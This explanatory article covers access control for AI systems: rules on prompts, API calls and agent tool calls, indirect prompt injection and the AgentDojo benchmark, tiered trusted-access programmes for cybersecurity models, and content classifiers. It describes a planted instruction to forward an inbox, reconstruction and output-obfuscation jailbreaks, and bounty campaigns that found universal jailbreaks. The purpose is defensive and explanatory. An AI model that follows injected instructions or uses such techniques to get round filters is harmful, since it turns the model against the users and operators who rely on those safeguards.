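# Access controls on prompts, API calls and AI agent actions

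## What does it mean to control a single prompt or agent action?

Access control, in computer security, determines who may do what with which resource. A file server uses it to keep most staff from seeing payroll records. Organisations that run or use AI systems now apply the same idea to language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting one word fragment after another. They set rules on users' prompts, the model's replies, and the actions the model takes through other software. A company might limit a model's security-research features to a few named employees, or stop an AI assistant from emailing files outside the firm. While in use, the system applies these rules to one request at a time.

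"AI interaction governance" has no agreed definition. Here it means rules that a system enforces on each prompt, reply or action. The word "policy" also has several meanings. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, found that security engineers use it for formal access rules, application developers for constraints on a program's flow and output, and AI researchers for softer norms, such as not flattering the user. In reinforcement learning, it can mean the trained model itself. Baracaldo's working definition, a set of requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them, is the useful one for this subject.

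### One request, followed through

Suppose an employee asks a mail assistant to summarise a budget document and email the summary to a colleague, Priya. The assistant is an agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop. In the loop described in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the agent takes in the latest observation at each step and produces either a tool call or a signal that it has finished. The surrounding software runs the tool call, and the result becomes the next observation. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, made up of the tool's name and typed arguments. A call to a mail tool, for example, would include a recipient and a body.

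The employee's sentence makes up most of the prompt, and the application adds the developer's instructions and a list of available tools. The application then makes an API call, a request from one program to another, to the company that hosts the model. The model returns a tool call for the budget document. The application fetches the document, adds its text to everything so far, and makes a second API call. The model then returns a tool call to send the summary to Priya. The application sends the email, reports the success in a third API call, and gets back a closing message for the employee. One prompt has led to three API calls and two tool calls.

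A control can act in three places along this route. At the prompt, the application can check who the employee is and whether the request is acceptable, but it can't yet check the contents of the document. At the API call, the model's host can check the customer's account (some providers sort customers into identity tiers) and scan the input and output text. At the tool call that sends the mail, a check can compare the recipient and the body with a rule before the mail goes out. Shi and colleagues place their control at the tool call because all of an agent's external effects pass through tool calls, and because a fixed rule can check a name with typed arguments far more easily than free text. However, the tool call alone does not show whether the recipient's address came from the employee or from a line that somebody hid in the document.

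Many agents discover and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. According to Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, MCP's authorisation rules cover only the authentication of the two endpoints and coarse scopes of permission. Such rules can establish that the assistant may use the mail service, but somebody has to write a further rule to determine whether it may send this summary to this person.

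### The parts of an access rule

The standard vocabulary comes from older systems. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a request by its subject (whoever or whatever asks), operation, object (the resource) and environment conditions, such as the time, the place or the current threat level. These terms apply to the mail example as follows.

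| Where the control acts | Who asks | Operation | Resource | A possible condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The employee | Submit a request | The assistant | The employee has finished privacy training |
| API call | The application, through the firm's account | Generate a reply | The hosted model | The host has approved the account for this use |
| Tool call | The assistant, on the employee's behalf | Send | The mail service | The recipient works for the firm |

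Administrators have two main ways to write the rule that joins these parts. Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to them, so that a Manager can open one set of files and an Analyst another. Attribute-based access control checks any recorded facts about the subject, the object and the surroundings against a policy. In a hospital example from Hu and colleagues, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner gets access once the hospital has recorded their job and department, without anyone editing the rule. If access also depends on recent training and physical location, an administrator using roles ends up creating a separate role for every combination, which practitioners call "role explosion".

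Attribute-based rules are particularly useful for agents because an agent's harmful calls often use the same tool as its harmless ones, with different arguments, and only a rule based on the arguments can separate them. For example, a role-based rule might allow analysts to send mail through the assistant, while an attribute-based rule can allow it only when the recipient's address belongs to the firm and the source document has no "confidential" label.

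Hu and colleagues also separate deciding whether to allow a request from enforcing that decision. A policy decision point takes in the request, the attributes and the policy, and returns a decision. A policy enforcement point sits in the path of the request and blocks it or lets it through. In the mail example, the enforcement point would be the code between the model's output and the mail server, while the decision could come from a separate service that many applications share. Either can fail while the other works. For example, the decision point may correctly refuse a request, but the assistant could still send the email if it has a second route to the mail server that bypasses the enforcement point.

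Describing agents takes a few more terms, because agents use somebody else's rights. Zhou and Zhang use *authority* for all the resources a party may reach and effects it may produce, and *permission* for a single allowed operation. A *grant* gives an agent part of the user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An *approval* is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of an expansion of the grant. Delegation is the problem of how a grant passes from a user to an agent, and on to other agents.

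In their running example, which resembles the mail assistant, an agent prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it, and delivers it to a named recipient. The agent needs separate authorisation to read the records, send them to a hosted service for processing, share the draft with the reviewer, and deliver the report. Delivery has its own conditions on content, recipient and approval. Sending records to the hosted service needs its own authorisation because it discloses them to that service, which is easy to overlook. In the mail example, if an outside company hosts the model, the budget document leaves the firm at the second API call, well before the assistant sends any mail.

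### Least privilege, complete mediation and the reference monitor

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles that researchers still draw on. One of them, *least privilege*, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The mail assistant only has to read one document and send one message, so it shouldn't be able to delete mail or open the rest of the drive. The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage.

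*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering an earlier check, because somebody may have changed the permissions since. They also recommended *fail-safe defaults*, which means that the system refuses any access that no rule allows. They reasoned that if an administrator forgets to write an "allow" rule, a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas a forgotten "block" rule lets the wrong person in and quite possibly nobody notices.

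The component that does the checking is what Anderson (1972) called a "reference monitor" in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. Anderson's monitor compares each attempt to reach a program, file or device with a list of what that user may do. It must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson found that a Honeywell operating system of the day did not meet these requirements. Its memory checks switched off whenever its supervisor program ran, so they did not run every time. Treating the supervisor as the monitor did not solve the problem, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse.

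The US government's current catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, keeps Anderson's three requirements almost word for word. However, none of the catalogue's baselines includes the reference monitor, not even the one for high-impact systems. Under Anderson's requirements, a language model cannot serve as its own monitor, because text it reads can change what it does and nobody can test it exhaustively. A rule that exists only in the model's prompt has the same weakness.

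### Why agents strain these ideas

These principles suit ordinary software because a programmer has fixed its steps in advance. A script that emails a weekly sales report reads one file and sends to one address, so an administrator can read the script and grant only those two permissions. An agent, by contrast, receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes, from a context that, as Zhou and Zhang write, "mixes instructions with external observations".

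Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Until the agent opens that email, nobody, including the user, can list the permissions the job needs. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. An agent with permission only to search for Alice's email would stall at this point, while an agent with permission for everything a to-do list might contain would violate least privilege. One of the recent emails also contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Like Alice's list, this instruction reaches the agent as text returned by a tool, and following it would require a new action.

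Older technologies had a version of this problem and solved it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, so callers could no longer control the network by whistling into a handset. Databases were open to "SQL injection", in which text typed into a web form ran as a command, until developers adopted queries that keep that text separate from commands.

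David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will get a comparable fix. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argues that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions because it only predicts the next fragment of text. Training a model to favour its developer's instructions and marking outside text as data are attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He advises putting more weight on deterministic safeguards outside the model, which limit what the system can do after somebody has fooled it.

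An agent should still use what it reads, which makes the rules hard to write. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that carries authority. The firm's directory may supply Priya's address and the budget document may supply the figures, but neither may add a second recipient. The user can also withdraw approval for a message while it waits in a queue, and a check at the time of the original request would miss that.

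### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse prompt injection and jailbreaking attacks, as the programmer Simon Willison complained in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (2024). By his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters inside a model, while prompt injection exploits an application that joins a developer's trusted text to untrusted text.

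For access control, the more useful distinction is who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's restrictions to get something the developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user by planting instructions in an email, web page or document that the user's agent will read. The outsider needs no account and no access to the system. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "indirect" prompt injection and also recognises a "direct" kind, in which the user's own input overrides the developer's instructions. From here on, prompt injection means the indirect kind.

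Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different controls. A provider can suspend the account of a customer who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but suspending the account after a prompt injection would punish the victim. Checking the user's identity does not help either, because the user is who they claim to be. David C calls the model in this position an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker with fewer privileges can steer it into using its own. In October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*).

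### How researchers score a defence

A mail assistant that refused every tool call would be safe from prompt injection but useless, so researchers report both security and usefulness. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes is usually called utility.

Many of the published results rely on AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built. It simulates an office suite (email, calendar and files), a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and gives the agent 74 tools for working in them. Each environment has its own user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker goal from the same environment. Using every possible pair gives 40 × 6 cases for the office suite,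 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for the bank, or 629 in all. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

In each case the benchmark gives the agent the user's task and places the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. When the agent stops, one short program checks the simulated environment to see whether the task is complete, and another checks whether the attacker's goal has been met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too.

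*AgentDojo* defines three measures. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent solves without an attack. *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it solves the user's task with no harmful side effects. The *targeted attack success rate* is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal, so 63 successes in the original 629 cases would be a rate of about 10%. Some versions measure the opposite of this last figure. UK Government BEIS's *AgentDojo*, an adaptation for the UK government's collection of AI evaluations, scores "security", meaning that the agent avoided carrying out the attack.

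AgentDojo remains in wide use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers. A low attack success rate on the benchmark can be a sign of incompetence. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

The choice of attack matters more. *AutoDojo* (2026) used an automated attacker that learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and it still raised the success rate against many defences that had looked strong against fixed attack texts. A good AgentDojo score against fixed texts therefore tends to overstate the protection. AgentDojo's tasks may also make some defences look stronger than they are. *StepGuard* (2026) also tests on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer and more open-ended tasks,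 where some third-party text contains instructions that the agent should follow. A defence that discards every instruction in outside content would fail those tasks.

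## How do AI providers decide who may send which requests?

Every API call carries a credential that identifies the sender's account to the model's host, and some hosts use the account to decide how much the model will help. The model may then refuse a prompt from one account and answer the same prompt from another. AI companies have taken this furthest in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests.

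OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer may send it to fix the code, and a thief may send it about stolen code. Security specialists call work that can serve either purpose "dual-use". A filter that sees only the text has to treat both requests the same way, so it either helps the thief or obstructs the programmer. Telling the two senders apart requires information from outside the prompt, such as a verified name, an employer with a security team, or the account's past requests.

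Shevlane (2022) called this general approach "structured access". The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely, so it can restrict who uses the model and for what purpose. These controls don't work on a copy on somebody's own machine, because its owner can modify it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applied the idea to cybersecurity, to give defenders a lead over attackers. It proposed that developers promote access to some capabilities, manage access to others, and deny access to the riskiest by default. One of its suggestions was to detect requests for dual-use help as they arrive and serve them only to authorised users, which is roughly what the large providers built in 2026.

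### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and split it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. Customers without approval stay on the standard tier, which allows everyday work such as secure code review. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and by late November only organisations could apply for it.

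OpenAI's safeguards outside the model can block requests that show signs of misuse, and the model itself is trained to refuse some requests. A tier can change either. When OpenAI launched Blue, it removed the outside screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but the model's own refusals remained. For Red customers, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how much each change achieved. In an internal test, the company measured how often each model complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialist model, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. For these requests, nearly all the gain came from retraining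 rather than from removing the outside screening. The test left out the ordinary defensive work that Blue is meant for, so it does not measure how much Blue helps there.

By 30 November 2026, OpenAI's help page for the programme matched models to tiers as follows.

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
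| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

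As an exception, a Blue user whose organisation also holds Red approval can get reduced refusals on the three models in that row.

Blue therefore loosens restrictions on the older general-purpose models but not on the newest ones. OpenAI became more cautious with Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for dangerous cyber capability in its own safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced security features. OpenAI said at the time that access through Blue would follow, but in mid-November it was still working on this and advised Blue users who wanted fewer refusals to choose GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna.

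### One question from three callers

Suppose a software company announces a flaw in its web framework. Three people each ask GPT-6.2 Astra to write a working exploit for the flaw so they can check whether their own test server is vulnerable.

A freelance developer with no approval gets the standard safeguards, and the model will most likely refuse the request. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* includes a sample response to a similar request. The model declines to build the attack but offers a tool that checks for the flaw and advice on fixing it, which would be enough for many developers.

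Blue approval changes nothing on GPT-6.2 Astra, so an incident responder who has it gets the same safeguards there as the freelancer, even with Daybreak switched on. The responder can instead send the question to GPT-6 Sol, where Blue reduces refusals.

A tester at a company with Red approval can get GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse fewer requests, but an owner of the company's account must first enable Red for a specific API project other than the default one. The tester's program must then set `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_red` in the request. The app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a toggle for this instead, which is off by default. Requests sent without the setting get the standard safeguards. The model may still refuse when the setting is on, because Red does not remove every safeguard.

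This arrangement follows the old principles of fail-safe defaults and least privilege. A mistake at any stage leads to a refusal, and the tester's everyday requests keep their ordinary protection. However, the setting does not show that the tester's company owns the test server. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for that, under terms that limit Daybreak to systems the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers, also warns that Trusted Access does not configure an agent's tools or the scope of a job. A Red customer whose agent can take sensitive actions still needs separate checks on the agent's tool calls.

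### Checking the sender and protecting the account

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. OpenAI then verifies the person's identity through a company called Persona, using a government ID and other signals such as the health of the person's device. For an organisation, Persona runs a "Know Your Business" check before OpenAI reviews whether it is suitable. Red customers must also enforce single sign-on, which routes every employee's login through one company system. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical", accepts API calls only from approved internet addresses by default.

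These checks establish who opened the account, but someone else may use it later. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes identity proofing, which ties a real person to an account, from protecting later logins. To protect those logins, OpenAI requires individual members to register a physical security key. The key holds a secret that never leaves the device, so an attacker who tricks the user out of a password still cannot sign in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because other devices could hold a copy.

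Sources give three deadlines for the hardware-key requirement. The earliest, 1 June 2026, was for a broader package called Advanced Account Security, and applied only to individuals using the most permissive models. That package allowed software passkeys, so it did not yet require hardware keys. OpenAI then set 1 September as the date for hardware keys, and its help page still gave that date in August. The November version of the page gives existing individual users until 1 October 2026, so that was the deadline that finally applied. Organisations follow a separate process.

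### From judging accounts to judging requests

OpenAI's early controls applied mostly to whole accounts. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, automated monitors looked for suspicious security activity and sent the riskier traffic to an older, less capable model. Affected users could get the newer model back by joining Trusted Access. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for Codex users, acknowledged that joining would not suit everyone and said the company planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases.

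By June, OpenAI had made part of this change. With GPT-5.6, it could hold back a single reply while an extra automated check ran, then release or withhold that reply. The same system covers biology, for which OpenAI has a separate trusted-access scheme. However, if an account had recently sent many risky-looking requests, OpenAI could run the extra check on everything the account sent, including questions unrelated to security or biology.

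OpenAI's API rules in late November also mixed the two levels. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access for up to seven days. If a customer labels each of its users with a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings. Without such labels, the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers that have arranged for it to keep no record of their data.

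OpenAI has good reason to keep both request-level and account-level checks. A false alarm on a single request affects only that question, while an account-level check can detect a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces.

### How Anthropic and Google do it

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also has three tiers above ordinary access, but every tier covers the same models and only the safeguards differ. Defense Access is for work such as malware analysis and incident response, and individuals may apply. Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by attacking them, and each organisation may have up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until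 it stops working.

Anthropic describes the evidence it wants in more detail than the other two companies do. A penetration testing firm, which attacks its clients' systems with their permission, can qualify by showing a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and proof of recent work. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation.

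The companies also set access at different levels. Anthropic's customers assign a tier to a role or a workspace, and on its Team plan the tier covers every user. With OpenAI, the caller chooses for each request, so less traffic runs under the looser safeguards. Choosing per request is more complicated, and much of OpenAI's troubleshooting page is for approved customers who still get refusals because they used the wrong project, key or setting.

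Google restricts access to an entire specialist model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, through its Fairwind Program. Flynn (2026) announced the program on 2 September, with more than 650 partners, in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The program prioritizes governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms, while other Google Cloud customers can use publicly available models to secure their code. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on applicants' security history and ethical record. Partners may give the model only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or resell it.

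All three companies forbid customers to share their access freely. Anthropic comes closest to an exception, because it accepts separate applications from firms that want to do security work for clients. In its "managed service" category, the firm's own staff must operate the model, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

### Who gets left out, and who gets in anyway

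By August 2026, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Tiers help those who pass the checks, but do less for an independent researcher who wants to do Red-level work, a new testing firm, or anybody in a region where Daybreak is unavailable. Verification can also fail. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users after correcting its own technical error, then asked them to apply again with no guarantee of getting it back. In a personal blog post, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, Vaughan (2026) reports that some users whose work OpenAI's filters had wrongly flagged could not reach the verification page.

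The companies have responded by widening the lower tiers and speeding up reviews. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a summary of an OpenAI announcement from April 2026, gives the programme's size as thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has made Red Team decisions take longer than that. Applicants for a higher tier get a lower one while they wait, if they qualify for it. These figures don't include how many legitimate applicants the companies turned away or how many dangerous ones they caught.

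Shevlane had considered the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer's hands, and current programmes leave the developer a lot of discretion. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations in Astra's first group of testers. When Google restricted access to an earlier security model in July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no selection criteria. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

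OpenAI says in the April summary that objective identity checks avoid arbitrary gatekeeping. That is fair as far as identity goes, but eligibility also depends on OpenAI's judgement of an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Anthropic, in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, is more open about its reasons for turning organisations away, which include the risk that a government could compel access and the risk that an organisation serving mainly military, intelligence or police customers would pass the capability on. Applicants can see these reasons, although only Anthropic decides how they apply.

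Stolen and shared accounts are the easier problem, since the companies can use defences from ordinary computer security. Hardware keys protect the login, but a program usually identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic therefore limits Defense Access to keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting API keys for that tier. It also limits the number of users in the two upper tiers. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down.

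None of this helps when an approved user has bad intentions or when a prompt injection has taken over their agent. The companies rely on monitoring to notice such cases, which is one reason Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data.

### Models that anyone can download

Account tiers have no effect on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for others to download. People can run these models on their own computers without anyone's approval. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access in February 2026, it expected many models with strong security skills, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon.

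Restricting a model therefore holds back a determined attacker only while the model is clearly better than what the attacker can download. Flynn describes Google's programme in much the same way, as an "adaptation window" in which trusted defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. The speed of approval matters because a defender who waits weeks for access loses part of this window.

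*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping smaller models widely available while limiting the most capable ones to hosted services or access agreements, with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access. This would work only if every developer able to build the most capable models cooperated, because a single open release would give attackers a copy that no provider could switch off.

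## How is the content of a prompt and its reply checked?

An approved account can still send a forbidden request, so organisations also check the text itself. The simplest checks compare it with a fixed list or pattern. More complex ones use a second model to judge what the text means. Either kind can run on the prompt before the main model receives it, on the reply before the user sees it, or on both.

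### Exact filters

A word list blocks any text that contains a listed word. For example, Databricks, which sells data and AI software, suggests that customers write a rule to catch the codename of a confidential project. A pattern instead matches text in a particular format, such as the groups of three, two and four digits in a US Social Security number.

Databricks' *Detect sensitive data with a service policy* describes a filter that recognises 15 kinds of data, including email addresses, card numbers and passport numbers. It either blocks the message or masks the sensitive value by replacing it with a placeholder. The filter recognises some kinds of data by format alone. A card number must also pass a checksum, an arithmetic test that only about one in ten random strings of digits pass. A bare nine-digit number could be a Social Security number or an order number, so the filter blocks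 it only if a word such as "SSN" appears nearby, but masks it even without such a word.

Databricks uses a stricter test for blocking than for masking because a wrongly blocked message is worse for the user than a wrongly masked number. It tunes blocking for precision, the share of blocks that are correct, and masking for recall, the share of sensitive values that the filter catches. On public test data, precision for blocking was 0.99 and recall for masking was 0.96. Precision falls when sensitive values are rarer, so a larger share of blocks would be mistakes in ordinary office traffic, where few messages contain a card number.

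Exact filters are fast (this one adds less than 50 milliseconds per turn) and give the same result every time, so an administrator can work out why one blocked a message. However, they can only check the form of a text. Databricks' filter does not detect names, places or organisations. A word list containing a merger's codename, "Kestrel", would block a question about kestrels and miss a message about "the merger we discussed in March".

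### Classifiers and thresholds

A classifier is a model that scores text by how likely it is to be forbidden. The operator sets a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. The operator needs a better classifier to reduce both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests at once.

Anthropic builds its classifiers from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. In an example from its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic's model, Claude, uses the rules to write many example prompts and replies, both allowed and forbidden. The company translates some of these into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trains one classifier on prompts and another on replies, adding harmless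 queries to the training data to reduce false refusals. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules and retrain the classifiers.

In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question held more than 300,000 chats with it. Four people got past all eight, none of them in the first five days. One of the four had a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works across a whole set of forbidden questions.

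The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them.

### Why separate checks left gaps

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests by Anthropic in which two kinds of attack got through this design. In a *reconstruction attack*, the attacker scatters a forbidden request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer prompt, and the model puts it back together. In an *output obfuscation attack*, the attacker gets the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without seeing the prompt.

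Both attacks exploit the fact that one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply. A classifier that has not seen the question cannot interpret a reply such as "use twice as much of the second one".

These attacks also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, it answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. The difference between the two suggests that somebody could find another attack that lowers the score less.

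Anthropic's solution was an *exchange classifier*, which checks the reply together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone. As the main model writes its reply, the classifier checks each new batch of text in the context of the whole conversation, and it can stop the reply partway through. Anthropic's existing prompt classifier worked well in this role without special training. However, it was larger than the classifier that had been checking replies, so the exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

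### A cheap check before an expensive one

To cut this cost, Anthropic split the work into two stages, an arrangement known as a cascade and described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one. The first stage can flag exchanges freely because a false alarm there uses some computing time but does not cause a refusal. It also needs to flag freely, because an attack that it misses never reaches the second stage.

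In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the large one. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run, so the cascade cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the large classifier on everything. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from a newer model and more efficient software.

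OpenAI also uses a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage looks for a sensitive topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

### A probe on the model's internal activations

The next version replaced the small classifier with something far cheaper. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. Normally the system discards these after use. A *linear probe* uses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

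p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations at one token, *w* is a list with one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and the constant. The function σ converts this total, called a logit, into a probability. Training finds the values of *w* and *b* that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

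One of Anthropic's two changes to the usual training method was to average the probe's logits over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

The second change deals with a problem in the training data, where each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening, because one of the two conversations is labelled "harmful". Anthropic gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but it is penalized heavily for giving a high score to tokens in a harmless conversation.

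The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

On roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did. The two tended to make different mistakes, and combining their scores worked better than using either alone. None of the attackers in these exchanges had been trying to beat the probe.

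In the final design, the probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their logits, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Anthropic ran this system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025, recording its decisions without acting on them. Out of every million exchanges, the probe would have sent about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system would have refused about 500.

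### What the paid attackers found

Anthropic offered rewards to people who could break each version, with a top payment of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Participants received eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one strategy that worked on all of them. Automated graders scored each answer for detail, and an answer counted if it earned at least half as many points as the answer from a model without safeguards. An attack was classed as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it produced such answers to more than five of the eight questions.

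The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated with the standard formula for rare events.

| System | Queries submitted | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
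| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but they are based on only 21 vulnerabilities and the intervals overlap heavily. If the final system had been as weak as the first, attackers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because the formula treats every query as an independent attempt, while attackers build on their earlier tries.

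For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the contest's eight questions, gave participants practice questions with marking guides, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. The systems protected different models too, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters less than the quality of the classifiers.

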